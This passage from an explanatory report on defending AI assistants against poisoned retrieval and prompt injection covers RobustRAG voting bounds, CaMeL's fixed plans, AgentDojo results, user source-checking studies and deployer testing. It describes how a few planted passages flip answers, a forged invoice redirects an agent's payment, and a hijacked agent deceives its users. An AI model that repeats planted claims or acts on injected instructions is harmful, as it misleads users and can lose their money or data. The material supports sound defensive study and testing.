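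Suppose the library's assistant works this way. For the question about Easter Monday, seven passages lead to the reply "open", two to "closed" and one to "I don't know". The leading answer has n₁ = 7 votes and the next has n₂ = 2. The rival bookshop now replaces m of the passages with false notices. In the worst case, every replaced passage had supported "open", so "open" loses m votes and "closed" gains m. The lead is then

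(n₁ − m) − (n₂ + m) = n₁ − n₂ − 2m

The winner cannot change as long as this number is above zero, which means

n₁ − n₂ > 2m

"Open" originally leads by 7 votes to 2. If two passages are replaced with false notices, "open" still wins by 5 votes to 4, but if three are replaced, "closed" can win by 5 to 4. The wording of the false notices makes no difference, because each passage has only one vote. In the PoisonedRAG tests, where the model read all the passages together, two false passages out of five were usually enough to change the answer.

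An outsider usually cannot replace passages but can add some, which push the lowest-ranked genuine ones out of the top ten. Xiang and colleagues' rule for this case counts only the remaining genuine passages and requires the leading answer to be ahead by more than the number of planted passages. Three added notices could still change the library's answer if they pushed out three passages that supported "open". If they pushed out the two that supported "closed" and the unhelpful one, "open" would win by 7 to 3.

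The guarantee also assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same passage. Xiang and colleagues therefore had the model choose the most probable token at each step. Even this does not make replies fully repeatable on a busy server, so random variation could still change the result of a very close vote.

### Combining replies in free text

Open questions are harder, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG's keyword method extracts the informative words from each reply and counts each word once per reply. It drops words that appear in too few replies, then gives the model the question and the remaining words, without any passages. If n replies say something other than "I don't know", the minimum count for short answers is

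minimum count = min(0.2n, 3)

With ten such replies, a word has to appear in at least two to stay on the list. A false name from one planted passage is therefore dropped, even if the passage repeats it ten times. With five replies or fewer, one appearance is enough, so the false name stays on the list and the model has to choose.

For longer texts, Xiang and colleagues run the model separately on each passage at every token, then add up the probabilities for each possible next token. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, one passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the two highest totals are too close, the software can use the token the model would have produced without any passages.

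### Certified accuracy

Several published defenses did much worse once attackers adapted to them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that one group retested eight defenses with adapted attacks that succeeded more than 50% of the time, and another retested twelve with adapted attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time. Xiang and colleagues therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of questions whose answers they can prove will stay correct whatever an attacker writes in a given number of passages. The proof holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defense works.

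The tests used 100 questions from each collection, with ten Google results per question, and allowed for one planted passage. The table gives percentages for multiple-choice news questions, short-answer news questions, and short-answer questions from Natural Questions. The short-answer rows use the keyword method.

| Model and questions | Ordinary system, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
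|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, multiple choice | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 80 | 76 | 70 |
| Mistral 7B, news | 69 | 71 | 38 |
| Llama 2 7B, news | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| GPT-3.5, news | 65 | 56 | 38 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 59 | 54 | 37 |

The ordinary system's certified accuracy is zero because nothing prevents a single passage from controlling the answer. In their main results, Xiang and colleagues report that RobustRAG has a minimal effect on accuracy in most question-answering tests when there is no attack. But their appendix shows that it lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on the news questions by nine points.

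A certified accuracy of 38% is a minimum, so RobustRAG may answer more questions correctly under attack. When the researchers planted a false passage of the PoisonedRAG kind, the ordinary system with Mistral answered 16% of the news questions correctly, while RobustRAG answered 72%. RobustRAG's accuracy against the best possible attack is therefore between 38% and 72%.

Even the 38% for short answers may be somewhat too high. The published certification procedure considers only words that appear in the genuine replies, so it seems to overlook the case above, in which so few passages produce a reply that a new word from a planted passage stays on the list. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, but they do depend on what the attacker can do. Mistral's certified accuracy was 71% when the attacker could add one passage and 59% when the attacker could replace one.

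RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as the ordinary system. A multiple-choice question, for example, took 0.62 seconds instead of 0.38. RobustRAG makes ten requests, but each contains only one passage, so the time does not increase tenfold. The models tested are old, and a better one would probably find the answer in more of the genuine passages, which would increase the lead and therefore the certified accuracy.

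### When a vote cannot help

Xiang and colleagues assume that an attacker controls only a few of the ten passages, because it is hard to get many pages to the top of a search engine's results. Certified accuracy on multiple-choice questions was still above 50% with three planted passages. On short-answer news questions, certified accuracy was zero with five.

The assumption is reasonable for well-covered subjects but not for a data void. All the pages about the hot-dog championship were based on one invented article, so a vote would have been nearly unanimous. Voting also counts pages rather than independent sources, so ten articles from the Chinese bicycle campaign could count as ten supporters.

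RobustRAG also has trouble with questions that need facts from several passages. If a visitor asks whether the branch nearest the station is open on Easter Monday, one passage may say which branch that is and another may list its holiday hours. The model reads each passage separately, so it answers "I don't know" both times. The software can instead show the model passages in groups of three, but ten passages then give only four votes, and one planted passage can spoil its whole group's vote. Xiang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, splitting such questions into simpler ones. The assistant could first find the branch and then look up its hours, although a mistake in the first step would carry over to the second.

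Later designs change how the passages are combined. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) samples documents with better reliability scores more often, and its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. The scores can come from the documents' search rank, which Xiang and colleagues deliberately ignored because attackers can manipulate it.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms many small groups from the retrieved passages and calculates an embedding for each group. It then looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of these embeddings, and uses the group at its center. This works if most groups contain no planted passage. For example, ten passages form 45 pairs, and a majority of them (28) are clean if two passages are planted, but not if three are (21). In a test with a fifth of the passages planted, accuracy was 71% and the attack succeeded 1% of the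 time.

Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far planted passages can move the combined embedding, but they don't prove that the answer stays the same. Opposite statements can have almost the same embedding, so even a small shift could be enough to change the answer in the bookshop's case.

### An email task with a fixed plan

Voting doesn't help an assistant that has to act on a single email. For such agents, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that untrusted text, once read, must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), follows this principle. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands describe how CaMeL works and test it against their own design.

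Suppose a librarian asks an assistant, "Find the latest email from our book supplier and send the delivery date to Maria." Before the assistant opens any email, a "privileged" model turns this request into a short program that fetches the email, extracts a date and sends it to Maria. The privileged model does not read the email.

An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. It marks the email's text as untrusted and passes it to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return the date. The date keeps the untrusted label. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the rules for the email tool. Suppose these allow untrusted text in the body of a message but require the recipient to come from a trusted source. The librarian asked for the message to go to Maria, and her address is in the library's own directory, so the interpreter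 sends it.

If the supplier's email had also contained an instruction to send the library's contracts to a stranger, the quarantined model might have returned something other than a date. But it could not have opened the contracts, and the program has no step for sending anything to a stranger.

This protection also rules out some useful tasks. If the librarian asks the assistant to pay the invoice in the email, the account number has to come from untrusted text, and a strict rule will block the payment. In *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, describe an even stricter default that rejects any tool call containing untrusted data, so Maria would not get the delivery date either.

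### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that Debenedetti also helped develop, has 97 tasks, such as managing email, banking and booking travel, and 629 tests with planted instructions. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks with its strict rules. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks, with task performance comparable to that of an unprotected system.

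Garby and colleagues got less favorable results when they ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without the checks on where data may go. The table excludes some of the runs with attacks because they didn't finish.

| Model | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
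| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |

Even with its checks off, CaMeL writes its plan before reading any untrusted text, and this alone stopped more than 99% of the attacks. In about two thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attacker needed a step that would not appear in the plan, such as a payment when the user had only asked for a summary of recent transactions. The checks stopped the five remaining attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by 45%. A bank would probably accept that loss for the added security, but it would not be worthwhile for an assistant that only manages a reading list.

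With only 16 tasks, these completion rates have margins of error above 20 percentage points. Completion may also fall more on banking tasks than on others, because payment details often come from a file or a message. But in tests by another rival system's developers, CaMeL completed only 7 of 21 tasks in AgentDojo's set for the workplace chat program Slack, so the low rate doesn't seem to be limited to banking.

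Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, can use untrusted data in certain ways if its plan allowed them in advance. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of the 48 runs, and across three models only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that reads untrusted text in a separate branch, which can return data only in a fixed format. On other benchmarks, this system completed 64 to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

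Fixing the plan in advance suits some tasks better than others. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the plan must then include alternatives for what the screen might show. A search agent often cannot choose its third query until it has read the results of the second. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) describes, includes tasks in which documents contain helpful instructions, and an agent that ignores every instruction it finds would fail these tasks.

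### Why a permitted summary can still be false

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user asked the agent to make the payment described in a text file, and the agent did so after the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Rules about where data may go cannot distinguish a genuine invoice from a forged one. CaMeL's developers reported a similar case and considered it outside what their system was meant to prevent.

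The same applies to a summary. If a visitor asks what the public wiki says about the library's holiday hours, the plan is to read the page, summarize it and display the result. The bookshop's false notice can mislead the visitor without any forbidden step. The quarantined model summarizes the notice correctly, and the visitor believes it and stays at home on Easter Monday. Because CaMeL tracks sources, the software could add that the information came from a page anyone can edit, but the visitor would still have to decide whether to believe it.

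Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL does not check the final answer, so a summary could pass a planted instruction on to its reader. In CaMeL's original evaluation, AgentDojo counted an attack as successful because the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word.

*Cordon-MAS* (2026) applies a similar separation to retrieval systems. It converts each passage into structured claims before any agent can act on it, whereas RobustRAG's model still reads the original text. This should make manipulative phrasing less effective, but it doesn't correct false information, such as a wrong "Easter Monday: closed" entry.

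### Training models to rank and judge sources

Developers can also try to change the model itself. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Wallace and colleagues proposed the first method for training models to rank instructions, in 2024. They wrote artificial conflicts between instructions from three levels of authority and trained GPT-3.5 to follow the instruction from the higher level. The 2026 paper extends this to five levels and treats violations of the highest level as the most serious. It also tests a way of marking each token's source inside the network. The marks mainly changed how readily the model refused a request, and did less to help it choose the right instruction in a conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) attaches a numbered rank to any stretch of text,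 so a single message can contain instructions of several ranks.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) concludes from recent evaluations that the ranking of instructions is still unreliable in commercial models. For example, most of the leading models usually obeyed the harmless request that ICML's organizers hid in papers.

The tests have gaps too. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that IHEval, an existing test of instruction ranking, gives the model ready-made tool results instead of letting it choose and run tools itself. A model that scores well on IHEval may not do as well when it works as an agent and runs its own tools.

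A model can be taught to judge an instruction's authority by its position in the prompt. Teaching it to judge a claim's credibility is harder because the claim's truth depends on facts outside the prompt. Tan and colleagues describe InstructRAG, a 2024 method that teaches a model to separate useful passages from misleading or irrelevant ones. Xiang and colleagues mention earlier work that trained a separate classifier to recognize misinformation, but point out that such methods offer no guarantee.

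Other methods, such as Astute RAG, use what the model already knows to filter retrieved passages. Tan and colleagues found these methods unreliable where the model knows little, which is also where planted text is most effective.

Training may help with particular subjects, as it perhaps did with COVID-19 in the health study, but a model cannot learn in training whether a notice about next year's Easter hours is genuine. The model might learn to give more weight to the library's own website than to a public wiki. That would be enough to counter the bookshop's notice if the retriever finds both sources.

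## What manipulated answers do to decisions, and what scale adds

A false claim that gets past every defense does harm only if someone acts on it. Most of the experiments described so far measured only the model's answer. *The Illusion of Choice* (Choi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, measured the decisions that followed.

The researchers set up an artificial decision task with known correct answers. Human participants made some decisions, and AI agents acting on a person's behalf made others. Both used a retrieval system that was either neutral or manipulated. In the manipulated version, the researchers poisoned the sources and also changed the developer's instructions so that the model would slant the evidence. The manipulation lowered the share of correct decisions by up to 50 percentage points for people and up to 28 for agents.

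These are the largest falls, but they come from changing the documents and the developer's instructions together, so they don't show how much harm the documents would do alone. An outsider can plant a document, but only someone who runs the system or has broken into it can change the developer's instructions. The 50-point fall is therefore a better guide to what a dishonest or hacked operator could do than to what a rival bookshop could do with access to a public wiki.

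The smaller fall in percentage points for agents doesn't necessarily make them safer, because the size of the fall depends on where it starts. An agent that dropped from 60% to 32% would lose nearly half of its correct decisions, while a person who dropped from 95% to 45% would lose slightly more than half. Agents also corrected their first decision far more often when they received new evidence (93%, against 40% for people). That helps when the evidence is genuine, but it may also make agents easier to mislead with a planted document.

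Even after the researchers' disclosure, only 60% of the people using the manipulated system recognized the manipulation. The false-alarm rate was 30% for people and 48% for agents. Suppose 100 people each use a different assistant, and ten of the assistants are manipulated. At the rates for people, six of the ten users with a manipulated assistant would notice, but 27 of the other 90 would suspect theirs too, so only 6 of the 33 suspicions (18%) would be right.

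People seem to notice deception far less when they get no warning. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants used an agent that an attacker had turned against them, across nine scenarios in fields such as healthcare and software development. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, and in some scenarios experts in the field were more easily deceived than others.

A wrong answer can mislead people without any slanted instructions. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), participants answered health questions using ten ordinary links, an AI Overview or a chat assistant. They gave fewer correct answers when the AI Overview was wrong, and they opened few pages.

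### Whether people check the sources

The best evidence on whether people check the sources of AI answers comes from their ordinary browsing. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed browsing in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and they clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits to those pages. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% for pages without one.

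This 1% understates how often people check. The researchers counted only the first three cited sources, and some Overviews may have changed by the time they collected the result pages in April. Someone who doubts an answer may run another search instead of opening a cited page, and many searches are too trivial to be worth checking.

People's own accounts are very different. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports 890 usable answers to a question about checking, from a survey by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute two months later. Three quarters of these people said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 25% mentioned comparing it with other sources. This can be consistent with the earlier result, because "sometimes" may mean one answer in fifty, though people may also overstate a habit they think they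 should have. About 11% said they check when something looks suspicious. Kelley and colleagues point out that this fails when the errors are hard to spot, and a planted restaurant tip looks the same as a genuine one.

People also rarely open an answer's sources when they are asked to judge its accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students assessed the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The click rate was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%, and the students were mostly satisfied with answers they had not checked. With so few participants, the exact rates mean little, but the low rates are consistent with the browsing data.

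Links can even make the problem worse for people who don't open them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which showing sources beside an answer made people more confident. Those who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the answer, but some still relied on it too much. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that 327 of 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions (9%) cited no source at all, and these tended to answer longer questions.

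Opening a link also catches only some errors. Readers can see when a model has misquoted a page, but if the page itself is false, it appears to confirm the answer. Anyone who followed the link to the hot-dog championship would have found the ranking the assistant described. To discover the hoax, they needed a second source independent of the first.

### How one page reaches many people

The same planted text can affect many answers at no extra cost. The Reddit study's formula for mentions, multiplied by the number of questions, gives the total:

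affected answers = questions on the topic × chance that the assistant reads the page × chance that it repeats the claim

*Illustration with invented figures.* People ask an assistant one million questions a month about canceling an internet contract. It reads a certain forum thread for 20% of them and repeats a claim planted there in 40% of those cases. The number of affected answers is

1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 80,000

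The 40% figure is realistic for the three open agents in the Reddit study, but the other two numbers are guesses. If 1% of the 80,000 people who receive these answers open a cited source, 79,200 don't.

Even an attack that rarely works can pay at this scale. If the assistant read the thread for only 1% of the questions, the claim would still appear in 4,000 answers a month. At $70 for a brand mention on Reddit, the upper end of one agency's starting price, each affected answer would cost less than two cents. The operator could easily miss the attack, since only 0.4% of the answers contain the claim. A test of 300 randomly chosen questions would have a 30% chance of finding none:

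(1 − 0.004)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Chance and awkward wording also cause many wrong answers, but these errors don't all favor the same side. Suppose 100,000 people ask an assistant which of two bookshops suits them better, and 10,000 get the wrong shop. If the errors are independent and equally likely to favor either shop, each shop gains about as many recommendations as it loses, and its net gain or loss is typically around √10,000 = 100. If all 10,000 errors come from a page that one shop planted, that shop gains 10,000 recommendations and loses none.

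The errors cancel out only in totals, such as the shops' sales. Each of the 10,000 people still gets bad advice, whichever way the other errors point. For a medical question, the number of errors matters more than their direction, because one patient's good luck doesn't help another.

Even a weak correlation between users' errors prevents most of the cancellation. If the errors of any two users have a correlation of 0.01, then by the earlier formula for related reports, the errors of 100,000 users cancel only as well as those of about 100 independent users.

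A shared source also makes second opinions less useful. Suppose five neighbors each ask an assistant whether the library is open, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, a majority of the five will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If all the errors come from the same false notice, the five answers are right or wrong together, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time.

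Some AI search products share more sources than others. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that ten AI search platforms concentrated their citations on the same websites, many of which let anyone with an ordinary account publish. But *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reviews earlier audits and describes low overlap between the pages used by Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini, all of which are Google products. Two people who use the same assistant are therefore more likely to share an error than two who use different ones. Asking a second assistant gives some protection, but less when only one page covers the subject.

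Choices can converge without any manipulation. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that when AI agents chose for people, the choices became less distinctive and less diverse. An attacker who influences a popular agent starts with users whose choices are already more alike.

Errors from one source are easier to correct than errors with thousands of separate causes, because the operator can fix all future answers by removing one page. But the operator first has to find that page, and people who have already canceled a contract or called a false phone number may never see the corrected answer.

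### Three deployments

The same false sentence does different kinds of harm depending on where a system gets its text and what it can do with it.

| | Closed company archive | Public search assistant | Agent that can spend money or send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to the sources | Employees, and outsiders whose emails or files the company stores | Anyone who can publish a page or a comment | Anyone whose page, email or invoice the agent reads |
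| What an error costs | One bad decision at a time, sometimes a very expensive one | Usually little per person, but many people may be affected | A lost payment or leaked data, possibly before anyone has read an answer |
| Who can notice it | A colleague who knows the subject | Mainly the operator, because each user sees only a few answers | The account owner or the recipient, often only afterward |

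*The Illusion of Choice* is closest to the case of the company archive, where an employee may be able to change both the documents and the developer's instructions. The company's best protection is its staff, who know the subject and can ask whoever wrote a document. This works less well for rare questions that only one person asks. Experts were also deceived in *Are You Sure?*, so a company can't assume its specialists will catch every error.

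The links that let users check a public assistant's answers also show outsiders where to publish, as *The RAG Paradox* (2025) points out. The researchers created a profile of an invented person, Vyrelin Drosamir, on sites that commercial systems used, and the systems then mentioned the profile in their answers. An invented name is an easy case, like the hot-dog championship. Hiding the links would still do more harm than good, because an attacker can guess that an assistant reads popular forums, while an honest user without links has nothing to check.

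Agents that shop or pay on someone's behalf seem easier to sway than people in some ways. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) altered web pages before shopping agents saw them and found that changes in how the choices appeared affected agents significantly more than people. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, people suffered the larger fall. The two results are compatible because a nudge on a product page differs from false evidence in a slanted summary, and an agent may well resist one and give in to the other.

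A loss can also be much harder to notice when it is spread across many people. If 4,000 people each waste $5 on a trip to a closed shop, together they lose as much as a company whose agent pays a forged $20,000 invoice. The company will probably investigate, but hardly anyone will complain about $5, and no single complaint would reveal the pattern.

### What a deployer can test

An organization that deploys a system can test for these problems itself. It can ask each important question in several wordings, including short, misspelled and leading ones, and run each wording several times. Whether the claim in the answer changes matters more than the spread in average accuracy. The questions should come from real users where possible, because a tester who invents them may overlook data voids.

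A deployer can also plant its own test documents. It should put them in a copy of the database, or alter search results before they reach the model, as in the Reddit study. Some documents should each make one harmless false claim and others should contain an instruction, since resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to the other. The deployer records whether the system retrieves each document, cites it, and repeats the claim or follows the instruction. The set also needs surprising claims that are true, which the Pravda audit and the main SearchGEO test lacked.

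The size of the test limits what a clean result can prove. By the 95% standard used for the hot-dog test, the true success rate after n failed attempts could be as high as about 3/n, or 1% after 300 attempts. That rate might be acceptable for a company archive that answers 1,000 questions a year, but a public assistant that reads a planted page for 200,000 questions a month could repeat the page's claim 2,000 times a month.

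Removing one source at a time shows which answers depend on a single document. For source i, the deployer compares how often the system makes a claim with and without it:

effect of source i = p(claim | all sources) − p(claim | all sources except i)

With ten sources this takes eleven sets of runs, so it is too slow for every answer but feasible for a sample. A large effect is a reason to check the source, though the source may be right. The library's own page, for instance, may be the only good evidence of its opening hours. A small effect can also be misleading. If the bookshop has planted two copies of its notice, removing one changes nothing because the other still supports the claim, so the deployer also has to remove groups of documents that may have a common origin.

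The most useful precaution after release is to record the sources behind each answer. The links shown to users are not enough, since *From Prompt to Recommendation* warns that the pages a system cites can differ from those it visited. A useful record contains the retrieved text, the date, the search queries, the developer's instructions and the model version. The text matters because someone can edit a page after the assistant has read it, and the instructions matter because *The Illusion of Choice* involved changes to both the text and the instructions. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* also recommends checking where a cited page came from, how it was published and how quickly the system began to cite it.

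With such a record, an operator who learns that a page is false can find every answer that used it and warn the people who received them. The operator can also search for new pages that are suddenly used in thousands of answers, a pattern no individual user could see. But the record also reveals what people asked about their health or money, so the operator has to restrict access to it and delete it after a reasonable time.

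The deployer of an agent should also test the step where a person approves a payment. Approval is weak protection if the screen shows only an amount and a name, because few people notice a deception they aren't looking for. It would help to show that the account number came from an email and differs from the one the company used last time. The designs that fix an agent's plan in advance already track where such data came from, so they could supply this information.

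### OWASP, NIST and Article 15

Existing guidance covers much of this, though under several headings. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation, published the third version of its list of the ten main risks for language model applications. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection comes first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which concerns what an AI system can do by itself. The other categories include data and model poisoning, misinformation, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings.

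Deployers can test for the top risk with documents that contain instructions, and they can reduce excessive agency by limiting an agent's payments. A false notice about opening hours is harder to classify. It contains no instruction and may never enter a model's training data, so it fits best under misinformation. In a company's own database, it could also count as poisoning. A deployer that tested only for the top risk would miss the false notice.

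Prompt injection still ranks first among LLM risks despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. That ranking is defensible if it reflects possible damage as well as frequency. Incident counts are also a poor guide to how common planted claims are, because someone who believes a false answer doesn't know there is anything to report. OWASP (2025) has published a separate list of risks for systems that act by themselves.

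The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing guidelines that apply its existing catalog of security controls to AI, with separate use cases for assistants based on language models, single agents and groups of agents. The guidelines are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and planted test documents are a way to test integrity. According to National Law Review, NIST's preliminary draft of a related document, the Cyber AI Profile, extends supplier checks to the origin and integrity of data and calls for human oversight of actions that involve AI. A record of sources and a well-designed approval step would serve these two aims.

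Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", as ISMS.online's *The EU AI Act August 2026 Deadline Has Been Delayed* summarizes it. Fastowski and colleagues cite the article as a reason to study questions that someone alters before they reach a model. Because "appropriate level" does not specify a number, results from tests like these could help a developer argue that its system meets the standard.

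The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law in force since July, postponed it. The new date is December 2, 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to VdA. The postponement applies to Article 15 because that article is in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, and the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

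Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives systems that assess people's creditworthiness as an example. A bank's assistant that reads a closed archive to judge loan applicants would therefore have to meet Article 15, even if it handles only a few hundred cases a year. A general search assistant that gives 80,000 people false instructions for cancelling their internet contract probably would not have to.
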